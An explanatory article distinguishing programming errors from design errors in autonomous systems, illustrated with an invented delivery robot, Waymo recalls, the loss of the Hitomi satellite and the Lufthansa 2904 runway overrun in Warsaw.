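# Programming errors and design errors in autonomous systems: how an unanticipated situation produces inappropriate behaviour

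## How a system gets from a situation to an action, and the two ways it can go wrong

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, aircraft autopilots, some missiles, and AI agents that operate a computer for their users. The builders of such a system therefore have to decide much of its behaviour in advance, when they can only partly foresee the situations it will face.

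Designers prepare a system for situations. A situation here is the state of the world, including the system itself, that should determine what the system does. Both a busy road and a nearly flat battery can be part of a situation. The situations that the designers provided for make up the system's situation list, which may be written as rules or, in a system trained on examples, only implied by the training data. Each situation on the list has a response, which is either an action or a rule for choosing one.

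Such a system can behave inappropriately for two reasons. A *programming error* is a mistake in the response to a situation that is on the list and that the system recognised correctly. A *design error* is a gap or a false assumption in the design, and it shows when the system meets a situation that its designers did not anticipate. A situation is unanticipated if it is missing from the list, whether nobody thought of it or somebody did and left it out. The two errors can produce the same accident, but a reviewer can look for programming errors beforehand by checking every response on the list, while that check will not reveal a situation that is missing from it.

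### The chain from situation to action

One can describe most autonomous systems as repeating five steps, often many times a second. The first is sensing, in which instruments turn the surroundings into data such as an image, a distance, an air pressure or, for a software agent, the contents of a screen. The later steps use only this data, so the program cannot tell apart two situations that produce the same data.

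The program then tries to recognise the situation by applying a test for each one on its list to what it has sensed. When a test succeeds, the program selects the response for that situation. More than one test may succeed at once, and the responses may be incompatible, so a fourth step resolves the conflict, often by a fixed order of priority. Finally, the system acts, for example by turning a motor or sending a command. The action changes the world a little, and sensing starts again.

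Programming errors enter at the third and fourth steps. The system has recognised the situation, but either the designers attached the wrong response to it or the program selects the wrong response when several conflict. Design errors first take effect one step earlier, at recognition. An unanticipated situation is not on the list, so the program cannot classify it correctly. The situation may match nothing, or it may pass the test for a listed situation and receive that situation's response. The second case is a misclassification, the assignment of a situation to a class it does not belong to.

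Researchers who study AI agents divide failures along similar lines. In *OSReward* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents that operate computers through the screen, annotators tagged every failed attempt with one or more types of error. A perception error means the agent misread the screen, for instance by missing an error message. In a reasoning-and-planning error, the agent perceived the screen correctly but formed a bad plan, such as repeating one action in a loop. In an action error, the plan was sound but the agent carried it out incorrectly, for instance by clicking on the wrong coordinates. These tags show the step at which a failure arose, but not whether anyone had provided for the situation, which is what distinguishes programming errors from design errors.

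### A delivery robot with four situations

An invented example makes the errors easier to tell apart. A robot the size of a picnic box carries parcels along the pavement at walking pace. It has a camera and a distance sensor, and its designers defined four situations for it.

| Row | Situation | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear path | Grey, level surface ahead with nothing standing on it | Drive on at walking pace |
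| 2 | Pedestrian ahead | Upright, moving shape of human size in the path | Begin braking 2 metres away, stop, wait until the person has gone |
| 3 | Red crossing light | Red lamp at a marked crossing | Stop at the kerb and wait for green |
| 4 | Fixed obstacle | Motionless shape in the path | Steer round it |

More than one test can succeed at once. If a rubbish bin stands at the edge of a crossing while the light is red, the response in row 4 is to steer round the bin, perhaps into the road, and the response in row 3 is to stop. The designers therefore added a rule that stopping takes priority over steering, and steering over driving on. A pedestrian, a red light and an obstacle can each be present or absent, so there are eight possible combinations. The four rows and the priority rule together give a response for all eight.

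If the programmer who enters row 2 types 0.2 metres instead of 2, the error is a *coding slip*. The specification, which defines what the software must do given its inputs, is right, but the code departs from it. At walking pace, about 1.4 metres a second, the robot needs 1.4² / (2 × 2) ≈ 0.5 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 2 metres a second every second. It recognises the pedestrian correctly but begins to brake only 0.2 metres away, so it hits the person's legs at about 1.1 metres a second.

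In a second version of the story, the programmer copies the figure correctly, but the specification itself gives 0.2 metres because whoever wrote it miscalculated the braking distance. This is a *wrong rule*. The code and the collision are identical to those in the first version, but checking the code against the specification would reveal only the slip. The programmer can fix the slip by editing one number, but someone must discover that the specification is mistaken before the wrong rule can be fixed.

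The other two failures can happen without a mistake in any row. Suppose workers have just laid concrete along a stretch of pavement, and the wind has blown their barrier over. The surface is grey and level, and nothing stands on it, so it passes the test for a clear path. The robot drives on at walking pace and sinks. Row 1 gives the right response to a clear path, and the code follows the specification, but nobody provided for a surface that looks like pavement and cannot support a wheel. The design assumed that whatever looks like pavement is pavement, which was false on that stretch.

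On another day, steam from a broken heating pipe fills the robot's view. The camera shows no grey surface, upright shape or lamp, and the distance sensor returns nothing usable, so none of the four tests succeeds. The robot's next action depends on whether the designers wrote a fallback, a response for when nothing matches. If they did, and the robot stops, the gap in the list only delays a parcel. If they did not, the robot's behaviour depends on details of the code that nobody chose with steam in mind. The motors may hold the last command they received, and if that command was to drive forward, the robot keeps moving without usable sensor data.

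Neither the concrete nor the steam is on the list, but the concrete is the worse problem. A program can at least detect that the steam matches nothing. The concrete does match, as a clear path, and the program cannot distinguish it from every other clear path the robot has driven along.

### Programming errors, bugs and faults

Programmers usually use "bug" to mean code that does not do what its author intended. Here, "programming error" also covers a wrong rule that someone coded correctly. There is good precedent for grouping the two in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), where a computer system may fail to deliver the right service either because the service does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. A coding slip is an example of the first,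 and a wrong rule is an example of the second.

The wet concrete, though, is also a case of the second, because the specification left it out. Avižienis and colleagues distinguished faults in the code from faults in the specification, whereas the distinction between programming errors and design errors is between responding wrongly to a known situation and failing to provide for the situation at all. The two sets of categories overlap but do not match one to one, so terms from one cannot simply be substituted for terms from the other.

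Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and showing that a program matches its specification, remove many slips but not the wrong rule. Harper explained why in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, written around October 2000. Formal methods show developers how to define a system but provide little guidance on which system to define. A proof takes the initial statement of required behaviour as an axiom, meaning that it is assumed to be true, so the proof cannot also establish that the behaviour is right for the environment. A proof that the delivery robot's code meets the specification with 0.2 metres in it would succeed easily, and so would a proof for the version that drives into the concrete.

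Engineers of dependable systems also use "fault", "error" and "failure" in fixed senses. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. In the delivery robot, the figure 0.2 is the fault. It lies dormant, possibly for weeks, until a pedestrian appears. The error arises when the person is 1 metre away and the program's state still calls for full speed. The failure occurs when the robot does not stop in time. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) gives an example of a fault outside the machine, in which poor lighting causes an error in face recognition and the error causes a failure.

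By these definitions, "programming errors" and "design errors" are both faults. The names are too well established to change, and they do little harm as long as the reader remembers that they refer to causes.

In this literature, "design failure" can refer to either kind of error, so readers have to check the example to know which is meant. Honig and Oron-Gilad review several schemes for classifying robot failures, and the categories differ between them. Carlson and Murphy, who studied how unmanned ground vehicles broke down in the field, count all errors that people introduce during design, construction or later modification as design failures. Honig and Oron-Gilad illustrate this category with a robot programmed to greet people with "goodbye". Under the definitions used here, that is a programming error, since the robot recognises that a person has arrived but gives the wrong response.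 Another scheme in the review, by Brooks, has a class called incorrect logic, which covers both bad assumptions and unforeseen conditions. Brooks groups it with crashes and timing faults as processing failures.

### The distinction in use

*Securing the Interface* (Ladkin, 2009) makes the same division using the example of a household robot that can bring coffee and pour it on request. Such a robot could also pour hot coffee over its owner's head, for two broad reasons. It may mistake the space occupied by the head for the space where a cup should be, or somebody may have programmed it to pour there. Ladkin describes the first as a conflict between the human's and the machine's views of the state of the world, and the second as a conflict of intent, while apologising for applying the word "intent" to a machine.

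The second reason is a programming error. The first overlaps with design error but is not quite the same. The designers may not have considered that a person bending to pick up a spoon would put their head where the cup had been, so the situation was missing from the list. Or they may have listed it, but the camera image was too noisy to distinguish hair from china, so the system misclassified the situation. That misclassification is a design error only if the designers had wrongly assumed that the camera was good enough.

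Ladkin also proposes a test for the list itself, the Procedural Completeness Criterion, which requires each agent involved in the task to have an explicit procedure for every reachable combination of the parameters that matter. Real procedures fail this test, even though it seems obvious. Ladkin cites the doctoral work of Bernd Sieker, who analysed the rules that staff on lightly used German single-track railways follow to dispatch trains by spoken messages, without signals. Sieker modelled the rules as states and transitions, and found intermediate states that the rules did not explicitly require staff to leave. The agents were people, so they used common sense to supply the missing steps.

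The delivery robot passes Ladkin's test for the three parameters in its table, because it has a response for all eight combinations. It still drives into the concrete, because the firmness of the ground is not one of those parameters. A system can have a response for every combination of its parameters and still lack a parameter it needs. Ladkin similarly concedes that hazard analysis, the systematic search for dangers during design, by definition considers only phenomena that somebody anticipated. The example is a British Airways Boeing 777 that lost thrust in both engines on its final approach to Heathrow in January 2008. When Ladkin wrote, the strongest candidate for the cause was a previously unknown form of icing in the fuel system.

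US military policy makes this distinction. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its glossary defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of intended functionality, or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". It lists "software coding errors" and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as separate possible causes, along with human error, malfunctions, jamming and decoys. The list is explicitly open-ended.

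The policy is under revision. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. On 23 September, after that deadline, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still treated the directive's review of autonomous weapons as a current requirement in *Winning by the Rules*.

The glossary's terms match the ones used here closely, but not exactly. "Software coding errors" most naturally means coding slips, and the glossary has no separate entry for a rule that someone specified wrongly but coded correctly, so that would have to count as human error. Decoys are unanticipated situations that an enemy creates on purpose, by building something that is not a target but passes the test for one. The phrase "as intended or designed" is also helpful, because a system can perform as designed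 but not as intended, as when a weapon fires on an unfamiliar civilian vehicle that passes every test for a listed target.

The Department of Defense calls that outcome an unintended engagement. It defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of such engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it expressly rules out doing this by never engaging any target. The makers of the delivery robot face the same constraint on a smaller scale, because keeping the robot in the depot would prevent collisions but also stop it from delivering parcels.

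## Programming errors: the situation is recognised and the response is wrong

A response usually has several parts. The delivery robot's response to a pedestrian contains a number, a sequence of steps and a condition for ending them, and the priority rule ranks this response against the others. The designers can get any of these wrong even when the robot recognises pedestrians correctly.

### Where a response goes wrong

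The 0.2 metres in the earlier example was a wrong threshold (a value at which a response begins or ends). Other parameters set the size or direction of an action. Suppose a bin stands slightly to the robot's right, so the robot should turn 20 degrees left. If the program counts left as positive and somebody enters −20, the robot turns into the bin. A wrong sign can do more damage than a wrong size, because if the machine keeps correcting itself, each correction increases the error.

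Designers can also misjudge how bad an outcome is. Many systems choose between actions by adding up the penalties for each and taking the action with the lowest total. Suppose row 4 lets the robot brush past an obstacle when that has a lower penalty than going round it. A detour adds 1 point per second, and contact should add 2 points for an empty carrier bag and 500 for a steel bollard. If the bollard's entry is also 2, a robot facing a five-second detour recognises the bollard, correctly calculates that contact has the lower penalty (2 points against 5), and drives into it.

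A response may lack a step. In row 2, the robot waits until the person has gone, but a person who bends down behind a bin is hidden from view and still there. Unless the robot also checks that the path is empty, it may drive into them. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, issued a recall in November 2026 that seems to involve a similar missing step. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, the officer was then briefly hidden from view, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

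Finally, the rows can all be right but ranked in the wrong order of priority. If the delivery robot's designers had ranked steering above stopping, the robot would steer around a bin at the edge of a crossing and into the road on a red light. A reviewer who checked the rows one at a time would miss the error. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed a wrong priority among the causes of its cars entering freeway construction zones, along with failures to recognise the zones.

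Any of these mistakes can be a coding slip or a wrong rule. The bollard's cost of 2 is a slip if the specification gives 500 and somebody copied the wrong line. It is a wrong rule if the specification gives a cost of 2 to every object less than 15 centimetres wide because its author was thinking of bags and twigs. The robot hits the bollard in both cases, so an investigator cannot tell from a video of the collision which mistake caused it. That takes both the specification and the code, and manufacturers seldom publish either.

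### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". FOX 7 Austin reported in *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* that the flood swept the car away.

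This is among the clearest examples of a programming error in public records. According to the filing, the defect is in the response, because a car that detects such water on a higher-speed road may slow but not stop. The delivery robot would do the same if its table gave "slow down" as the response to deep puddles.

The word "potentially" means that the software had not established that the road was impassable. When software can only estimate a danger, the designers must decide how likely the danger has to be before the car stops. Let *p* be the probability that the water is impassable, *L* the harm from driving into impassable water, and *D* the harm from stopping. The average harm from driving on is *pL*, so the car should stop when *p* is greater than *D*/*L*. A system that uses this rule with *D* = 1 and *L* = 100 stops at any probability above 1 per cent. If somebody wrongly sets *L*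 at 5, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and a car that estimates the probability at 10 per cent drives into the water.

Those numbers are invented, and Waymo has not explained how its software weighs flood water. It left the cause field in its filing blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault was a coding mistake or a wrong rule. The restriction to higher-speed roads suggests that road speed affected the response. Waymo may have deliberately made the software less likely to stop on fast roads, where a stationary car risks being hit from behind, but this is a guess.

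Designers can also make a car too cautious. In early May a Waymo blocked traffic on North Lamar in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through. Lowering the threshold for stopping prevents some cars from floating away, but it also makes others stop for water they could safely drive through.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected when a whole fleet runs the same software. On the day of the accident, it applied an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This could reduce how often cars met a flooded lane, but it did not correct their response to one.

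Waymo's robotaxis met several flooded streets in Atlanta the following month. Waymo said in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) that the streets had flooded before the weather service sent a flash flood advisory, one of the inputs to Waymo's weather monitoring. The company did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

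One of the Atlanta cars may have had a different problem. Its passenger, a videographer for the newspaper, said that it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, whereas the San Antonio car had slowed down. A car that does not slow may not have recognised the water, and a better response to recognised water would not have helped it. Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads* also describes the original defect as an apparent inability to determine when an area is too flooded to cross. That description fits the Atlanta passenger's account better than it fits Waymo's filing, although the word "potentially" in the filing leaves some room for it.

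NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May acknowledging the recall, required Waymo to describe its final remedy in an amended report. Waymo was still developing that remedy on 14 May, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

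### A utility pole in Phoenix

An earlier Waymo accident shows a wrong cost more directly. On 21 May 2024 an empty car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo wrote that such a collision could happen only when four conditions held together:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
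2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. No other object stood near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

The second condition implies that the car detected the pole, because software cannot score an object it has not detected, but the filing does not say so directly. The filing also does not give the score or explain the scale. Judging by its name, the score presumably estimates how much damage a collision with the object would do. If so, a low score for a utility pole is the same mistake as the 2 points for the bollard.

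It is less certain how the software classified the pole. If it recognised a pole and gave poles a low score, this was a programming error. If it mistook the pole for something soft, such as a tall weed, the low score was reasonable and the error was in classification. Waymo described its software update as improving the system's "response to pole or pole-like permanent objects", which supports the first explanation but does not prove it.

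Waymo also updated its maps to ensure that they met the company's specifications by including a hard road edge near poles. The wording implies that the specification was sound and that the map of the alley also contained an error, because it did not meet that specification. By 6 June all 672 recalled vehicles had the new software and the new map.

The fourth condition helps to explain how such an error can stay hidden. A bin beside the pole could have prevented the collision, because the software would have steered round the bin and so missed the pole. The recall covered software and maps dating back to March 2022, and in that time a car could presumably have passed many poles without all four conditions holding at once.

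### The loss of Hitomi

Japan's X-ray observatory Hitomi broke up in orbit on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after its launch. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, reconstructed the loss from telemetry and simulations. Its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes two errors. First, the satellite's software calculated that it was rotating when it was not. Hours later, a safety mode that should have stopped the resulting rotation made it far worse.

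Hitomi used a star tracker to work out its orientation and a gyroscope unit to measure how fast it was turning. Gyroscopes have a small bias, so they report a slight rotation even when nothing moves. The control software estimated this bias by comparing the two instruments, then subtracted it from the gyroscope reading. After each turn towards a new target, the software restarted the estimate with settings that let the estimate jump to a high value and then settle quickly. The designers chose those settings to gain observing time.

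On 26 March the star tracker dropped out just after the restart, and the estimated bias stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The true rotation was about zero, so subtracting the bias gave an apparent rotation at that speed in the opposite direction. The software tried to cancel this apparent rotation using the satellite's reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft when they change speed, and so made the satellite rotate.

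The star tracker recovered about four minutes later. By then the calculated orientation was wrong by roughly 21.7 × 4/60 ≈ 1.4 degrees. To guard against occasional noise, the designers had set the software to reject any star-tracker reading more than 1 degree from its own calculation, so it rejected the correct reading and continued to do so as the gap grew. A sun sensor could have exposed the mistake, but the designers feared that it would interrupt observations needlessly, because its main field of view was narrower than the range of angles at which Hitomi normally observed. They instead had the software check the Sun's direction using the calculated orientation, so the check relied on the same calculation it was meant to test.

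Up to this point, the response suited the situation that the software had calculated, since the wheels should counter a rotation. The first error was a design error, because the design made no provision for a bias estimate that stuck at a high value. Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory* reports that nobody foresaw this scenario. The designers had come close to anticipating it. JAXA records that reviewers had discussed the temporary rise in the estimate, and that the project had considered automatic detection of missing star-tracker updates before leaving that job to staff on the ground.

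The second was a programming error. Over the next six hours the reaction wheels accumulated momentum, reaching 112 newton-metre-seconds in the last telemetry, against a limit of 120. When they passed the limit, the software correctly detected that the wheels could no longer control the satellite. It switched to a safe mode designed to stop the rotation with thrusters and turn the solar panels towards the Sun. The designers had listed this situation and specified a suitable response, but it relied on a table of numbers that converted a desired turn into firing times for four thrusters, and some of those numbers had the wrong sign.

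The mistake dated from 25 February. Hitomi was about to extend a long boom carrying some of its instruments, which would change the distribution of its mass, so a support company was calculating new thruster parameters. One software tool produced some negative numbers, which the operator had to make positive before entering them in a second tool. The operator was doing the job for the first time and did not know about the conversion. The tools' developers had built them for their own use in testing, without a manual. Another operator sent the parameters to the satellite on 28 February. They did no harm for almost four weeks because the satellite did not need them.

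In JAXA's simplified example, the software requests 100 units of torque, or turning force, in the negative direction around one axis. The firing times for the four thrusters should be 0, 100, 0 and 100 seconds, but the wrong signs in the parameters make them 0, −100, 0 and −100. To save fuel, the software then subtracts the smallest of the four times from each. Subtracting −100 gives 100, 0, 100 and 0. These are the firing times for a turn in the positive direction, so each attempt to slow a positive spin sped it up.

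Before the thrusters fired, Hitomi was turning about once every 16.6 hours. JAXA's structural analysis found that its solar panels would break off if it spun around the same axis at about 150 degrees a second, some 25,000 times faster. Both panels probably broke off at their bases within about half an hour of the switch to safe mode.

It took both errors to destroy the satellite. With correct thruster parameters, the safe mode should have stopped the slow rotation and left Hitomi waiting for instructions. If the false rotation had not occurred, the wrong parameters would have had no effect until something else triggered the safe mode. The parameters count as a coding slip here, although they were in a data table, because the table required positive values and the operator entered negative ones. JAXA blamed the missing manual, the lack of training and its own failure to check, as well as the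 operator.

### Testing a response that is on the list

Hitomi's operators had a simulator that could have caught the wrong signs. One operator orally asked another to run it but did not explain that the new thruster parameters needed checking, and nobody verified the result. When JAXA later ran a simulation with the faulty parameters, the rotation accelerated until it was fast enough to break off the solar panels. JAXA now requires operators to test any parameters not verified before launch in a simulator or something comparable before sending them to a spacecraft.

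Programming errors are easier to test for than design errors. A test needs a situation and an expected result, and for a programming error the designers have already listed the situation. From row 2, a tester can see the need to put a dummy in front of the delivery robot and check that it stops in time, before it meets a real pedestrian. Nothing in the table would lead a tester to try the robot on wet concrete, because no row lists it.

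These errors can still be hard to find by testing, because they can depend on combinations of conditions. The delivery robot's three parameters give eight cases, which a tester could try in a morning. The four conditions in the utility-pole recall give 2⁴ = 16 cases, and a collision follows only when all four hold. A tester who started with none of the conditions holding and varied one at a time would see the car pass every test. Twenty such conditions would give more than a million cases. Engineers can run many of these in simulation, but they still have to know which conditions matter.

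Once engineers have found an error, they can also keep the test that exposes it and run it on every later version of the software. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argued in Robohub's *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018) that when a car perceives the world correctly but decides wrongly, developers fix the mistake and it will probably never happen again. This is plausible for a wrong sign in a table but looks too optimistic for behaviour that depends on many conditions at once. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's late-2025 update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

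A more basic limit is that a test whose expected result comes from the specification will pass code that follows a wrong rule in that specification, as will the proofs that Harper described. For instance, if Waymo's specification required its cars only to slow for possible flood water on fast roads, a test based on it would have passed the car that floated away.

The remedy is to take the expected result from a source other than the rule being tested. The test "the robot stops before it touches the dummy" exposes the bad braking distance whether the mistake is in the code or in the specification. Such a test is harder to write for flood water, because somebody has to decide how deep is too deep and how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one flooded car. A test that required a stop at any standing water would have caught the fault in San Antonio, but the car that blocked North Lamar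 would have passed it.

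## Design errors: when the assumptions about the world are false

The delivery robot's bad braking distance was a mistake about what the machine should do, whereas the wet concrete exposed a false assumption about the world. Software engineers have a notation for distinguishing these two kinds of mistake.

### Requirement, specification and world

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who study how people decide what software should do, developed this notation in the 1990s. Zave dates its mature form to their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". The notation starts with the *requirement*, R, a statement about the world that people want the machine to make true. One requirement for the delivery robot is that it never drives onto ground that cannot hold it.

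No programmer can turn that sentence directly into code, because the robot has no sensor for the strength of the ground. The *specification*, S, can refer only to what the machine can sense and do. For example, it can state that the robot should drive on if the camera shows a grey, level surface with nothing standing on it. The *domain assumptions*, W (for "world"), connect this instruction to the requirement. They are statements about the surroundings that must be true for the specified behaviour to be safe. Here, W is the assumption that every grey, level surface on the route can carry a loaded robot.

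The program, P, is the code itself. The designers want two links to hold:

- P satisfies S.
- W, S ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows logically from those on its left. If the assumptions in W are true and the machine behaves as S requires, R must be true.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) applies the model to a locked building. The requirement is that only authorised people get in. A computer cannot sense authority, so the specification is to unlock the door for anyone who enters a valid password. The domain assumptions (W) are that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. The same software may work well in an office but fail in a care home, where W is false because residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

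Each kind of error has an exact place in the model. For example, when the robot responds to a pedestrian, R is that the robot stops before it touches the person. W includes the assumptions that the robot travels at 1.4 metres per second and that its brakes slow it at 2 metres per second squared.

| Error | Does P satisfy S? | Does R follow from W and S? | Is W true? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
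| Coding slip | No | Yes | Yes | S says to brake at 2 metres, but the code says 0.2 |
| Wrong rule | Yes | No | Yes | S says to brake at 0.2 metres |
| Design error | Yes | Yes | No | S says to brake at 2 metres, but the pavement is icy |

Suppose that on ice the brakes slow the robot by only 0.4 metres a second every second. It then needs 1.4² / (2 × 0.4) = 2.45 metres to stop. It starts braking 2 metres from the pedestrian, as it should, and reaches them at 0.6 metres a second. The code matches the specification, and the reasoning from W and S to R is valid, but one of its premises, the figure for the brakes, is false.

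Designers rarely write down all of W. Nobody at the robot company recorded the belief that grey surfaces bear weight. If W contained only the recorded assumptions, R would never have followed from it, and the mistake about concrete would count as a wrong rule. W therefore has to include the unstated assumptions that the designers relied on. In practice, one can classify an error by asking what a colleague would need to know to find it. A colleague could find the bad braking distance by redoing the calculation from the designers' own beliefs. To find the problem with ice or concrete, the colleague would need a fact about the world that the designers lacked or chose to leave out.

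### Verification and validation

Engineers check a system through verification and validation, which Easterbrook defines in terms of this model. Verification means checking whether P satisfies S, and whether S achieves R, assuming W is true. Validation means checking whether the designers have found all the relevant requirements and facts about the world.

If the specification S is precise, software can do much of the work of comparing P with it. Software could also check in principle that R follows from W and S, but only if all three were stated precisely, so people usually do this by hand, if at all. Easterbrook considers validation always subjective, because two people can disagree about what is true of the same world.

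Verification can catch coding slips and wrong rules, but it cannot catch a false W, because it takes W as given. Harper described this limit for mathematical proofs of software. To find the false assumption, the designers need somebody who knows the place where the machine will work, such as a person who has walked those pavements in January. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, likewise concludes that validation depends heavily on domain knowledge.

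Easterbrook also gives an aviation example from Jackson. Reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft by directing engine thrust forwards, is especially dangerous in flight, so pilots must be able to use it only while the aircraft is moving along the runway. The software cannot sense this motion directly, so the specification allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning. This assumes that the wheels turn when, and only when, the aircraft is moving on the runway. Easterbrook imagines the assumption failing because mice have stowed away in the wheel compartments and run on the wheels during the flight. The opposite failure, in which wheels on a runway do not turn as expected, contributed to a real accident.

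### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) sets out the logic that determined when the aircraft could brake.

The A320 had three ways to slow down after landing. Besides thrust reversers and wheel brakes, it had ground spoilers, panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and so press the aircraft onto its wheels. Each worked only if the aircraft passed a test:

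- The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on the shock absorber of each main landing gear leg, or wheels on both main legs turning at more than 72 knots.
- The reversers needed the same load on both shock absorbers, with no alternative.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, needed wheels on both main legs turning at more than 80 per cent of a reference speed that a computer calculated.

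The pilots chose when to request spoilers and reverse thrust, but they could not override these tests, even in an emergency. The design therefore assumed that an aircraft on a runway would soon press hard on both main legs or, for the spoilers, spin up the wheels on both sides, as it does in an ordinary landing.

Before this landing, other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower reported a wind that would have been partly a headwind. But a weather front was crossing the airfield, and at touchdown the flight recorder showed an 18-knot tailwind, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched first, 770 metres along a wet runway 2,800 metres long. The left leg did not register contact until nine seconds later,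 at 1,525 metres.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) estimated the weight on the wheels. At 149 knots the wings were still supporting 49.5 tonnes, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear. The test required 6.3 tonnes on each of the two main shock absorbers, or 12.6 tonnes in total. Even with its wings level, the aircraft would have failed the test for about four seconds, until it slowed to about 143 knots. The aircraft did not pass the wheel-speed test either. Leyman concluded that the tyres touching the runway were aquaplaning, or sliding on a layer of water, and so did not spin up.

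The spoilers could have removed the lift that kept weight off the wheels, but they could deploy only once that weight was on the wheels. They were fully extended two seconds after the left landing gear registered contact, and the thrust reversers reached full power three seconds later. By then the aircraft had about 900 metres of runway left. It went off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond.

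The investigators found the aircraft serviceable and reported no departure from its braking logic. The program P satisfied its specification S, and S would have achieved the requirement R for an aircraft that settles normally. The assumption about the world, W, was false on this landing. The aircraft was on the runway, but its wheels were neither carrying enough weight nor turning fast enough, so the logic produced the response meant for an aircraft in flight.

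The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, since they could still have abandoned the landing. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their ability to brake, and recommended that Airbus consider an emergency way to use the spoilers and reversers without passing the tests.

### The objection that the logic was sound

Harper argues that the braking system had no design flaw. An aircraft that brakes while its weight is uneven may veer off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as dangerous as running off the end, so the system correctly waited until the weight was even. Harper mainly blames the wind information from air traffic control, and concludes more generally that conditions can exceed a machine's limits so far that even the correct decision leads to an accident.

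Harper is right that withholding full braking from an unevenly loaded aircraft is reasonable, so the accident does not show that the designers chose a wrong rule for that situation. But Harper wrote partly from memory, as a footnote acknowledges, and the argument does not quite match how the aircraft worked. According to the accident report, the spoilers and reversers required weight on the shock absorbers, but the wheel brakes did not. The danger of uneven wheel braking is a weaker reason to hold back the spoilers, which act on the wings and help to settle the aircraft.

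Later changes to the A320 count against the objection, because they show that there was a middle course between full braking and none. France's civil aviation authority, the DGAC, ordered airlines to activate a function that its directive, *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), describes as a way to reduce delays in braking in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways. The US Federal Aviation Administration imposed the same change in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998), which explains that the function lets the spoilers rise partway when only one main leg is compressed.

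In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320-111, -211, and -231 Airplanes* (1994), the FAA had already ordered new landing gear shock absorbers that would allow earlier braking, because it judged that delays in sensing a landing made the aircraft unsafe. One commenter argued, much as Harper would later, that the existing shock absorbers were adequate when airlines operated the aircraft within its certified limits, but the FAA disagreed. The directive is weaker evidence about Warsaw because it does not mention the crash, and the Airbus bulletin describing the modification was issued three months before the crash.

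It is less clear whether different logic would have prevented the accident. Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres from the start of the runway to stop. If contact by one main leg and the nose wheel had been enough to start the braking sequence, as on the Airbus A330 and A340, it would have stopped after 2,745 metres, 55 metres before the end of the runway. Leyman had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values, however. Leyman's discussion gives a shorter distance of 2,510 metres, but in the accompanying table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. With the original logic, an aircraft landing level and within Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind would have stopped after 2,225 metres.

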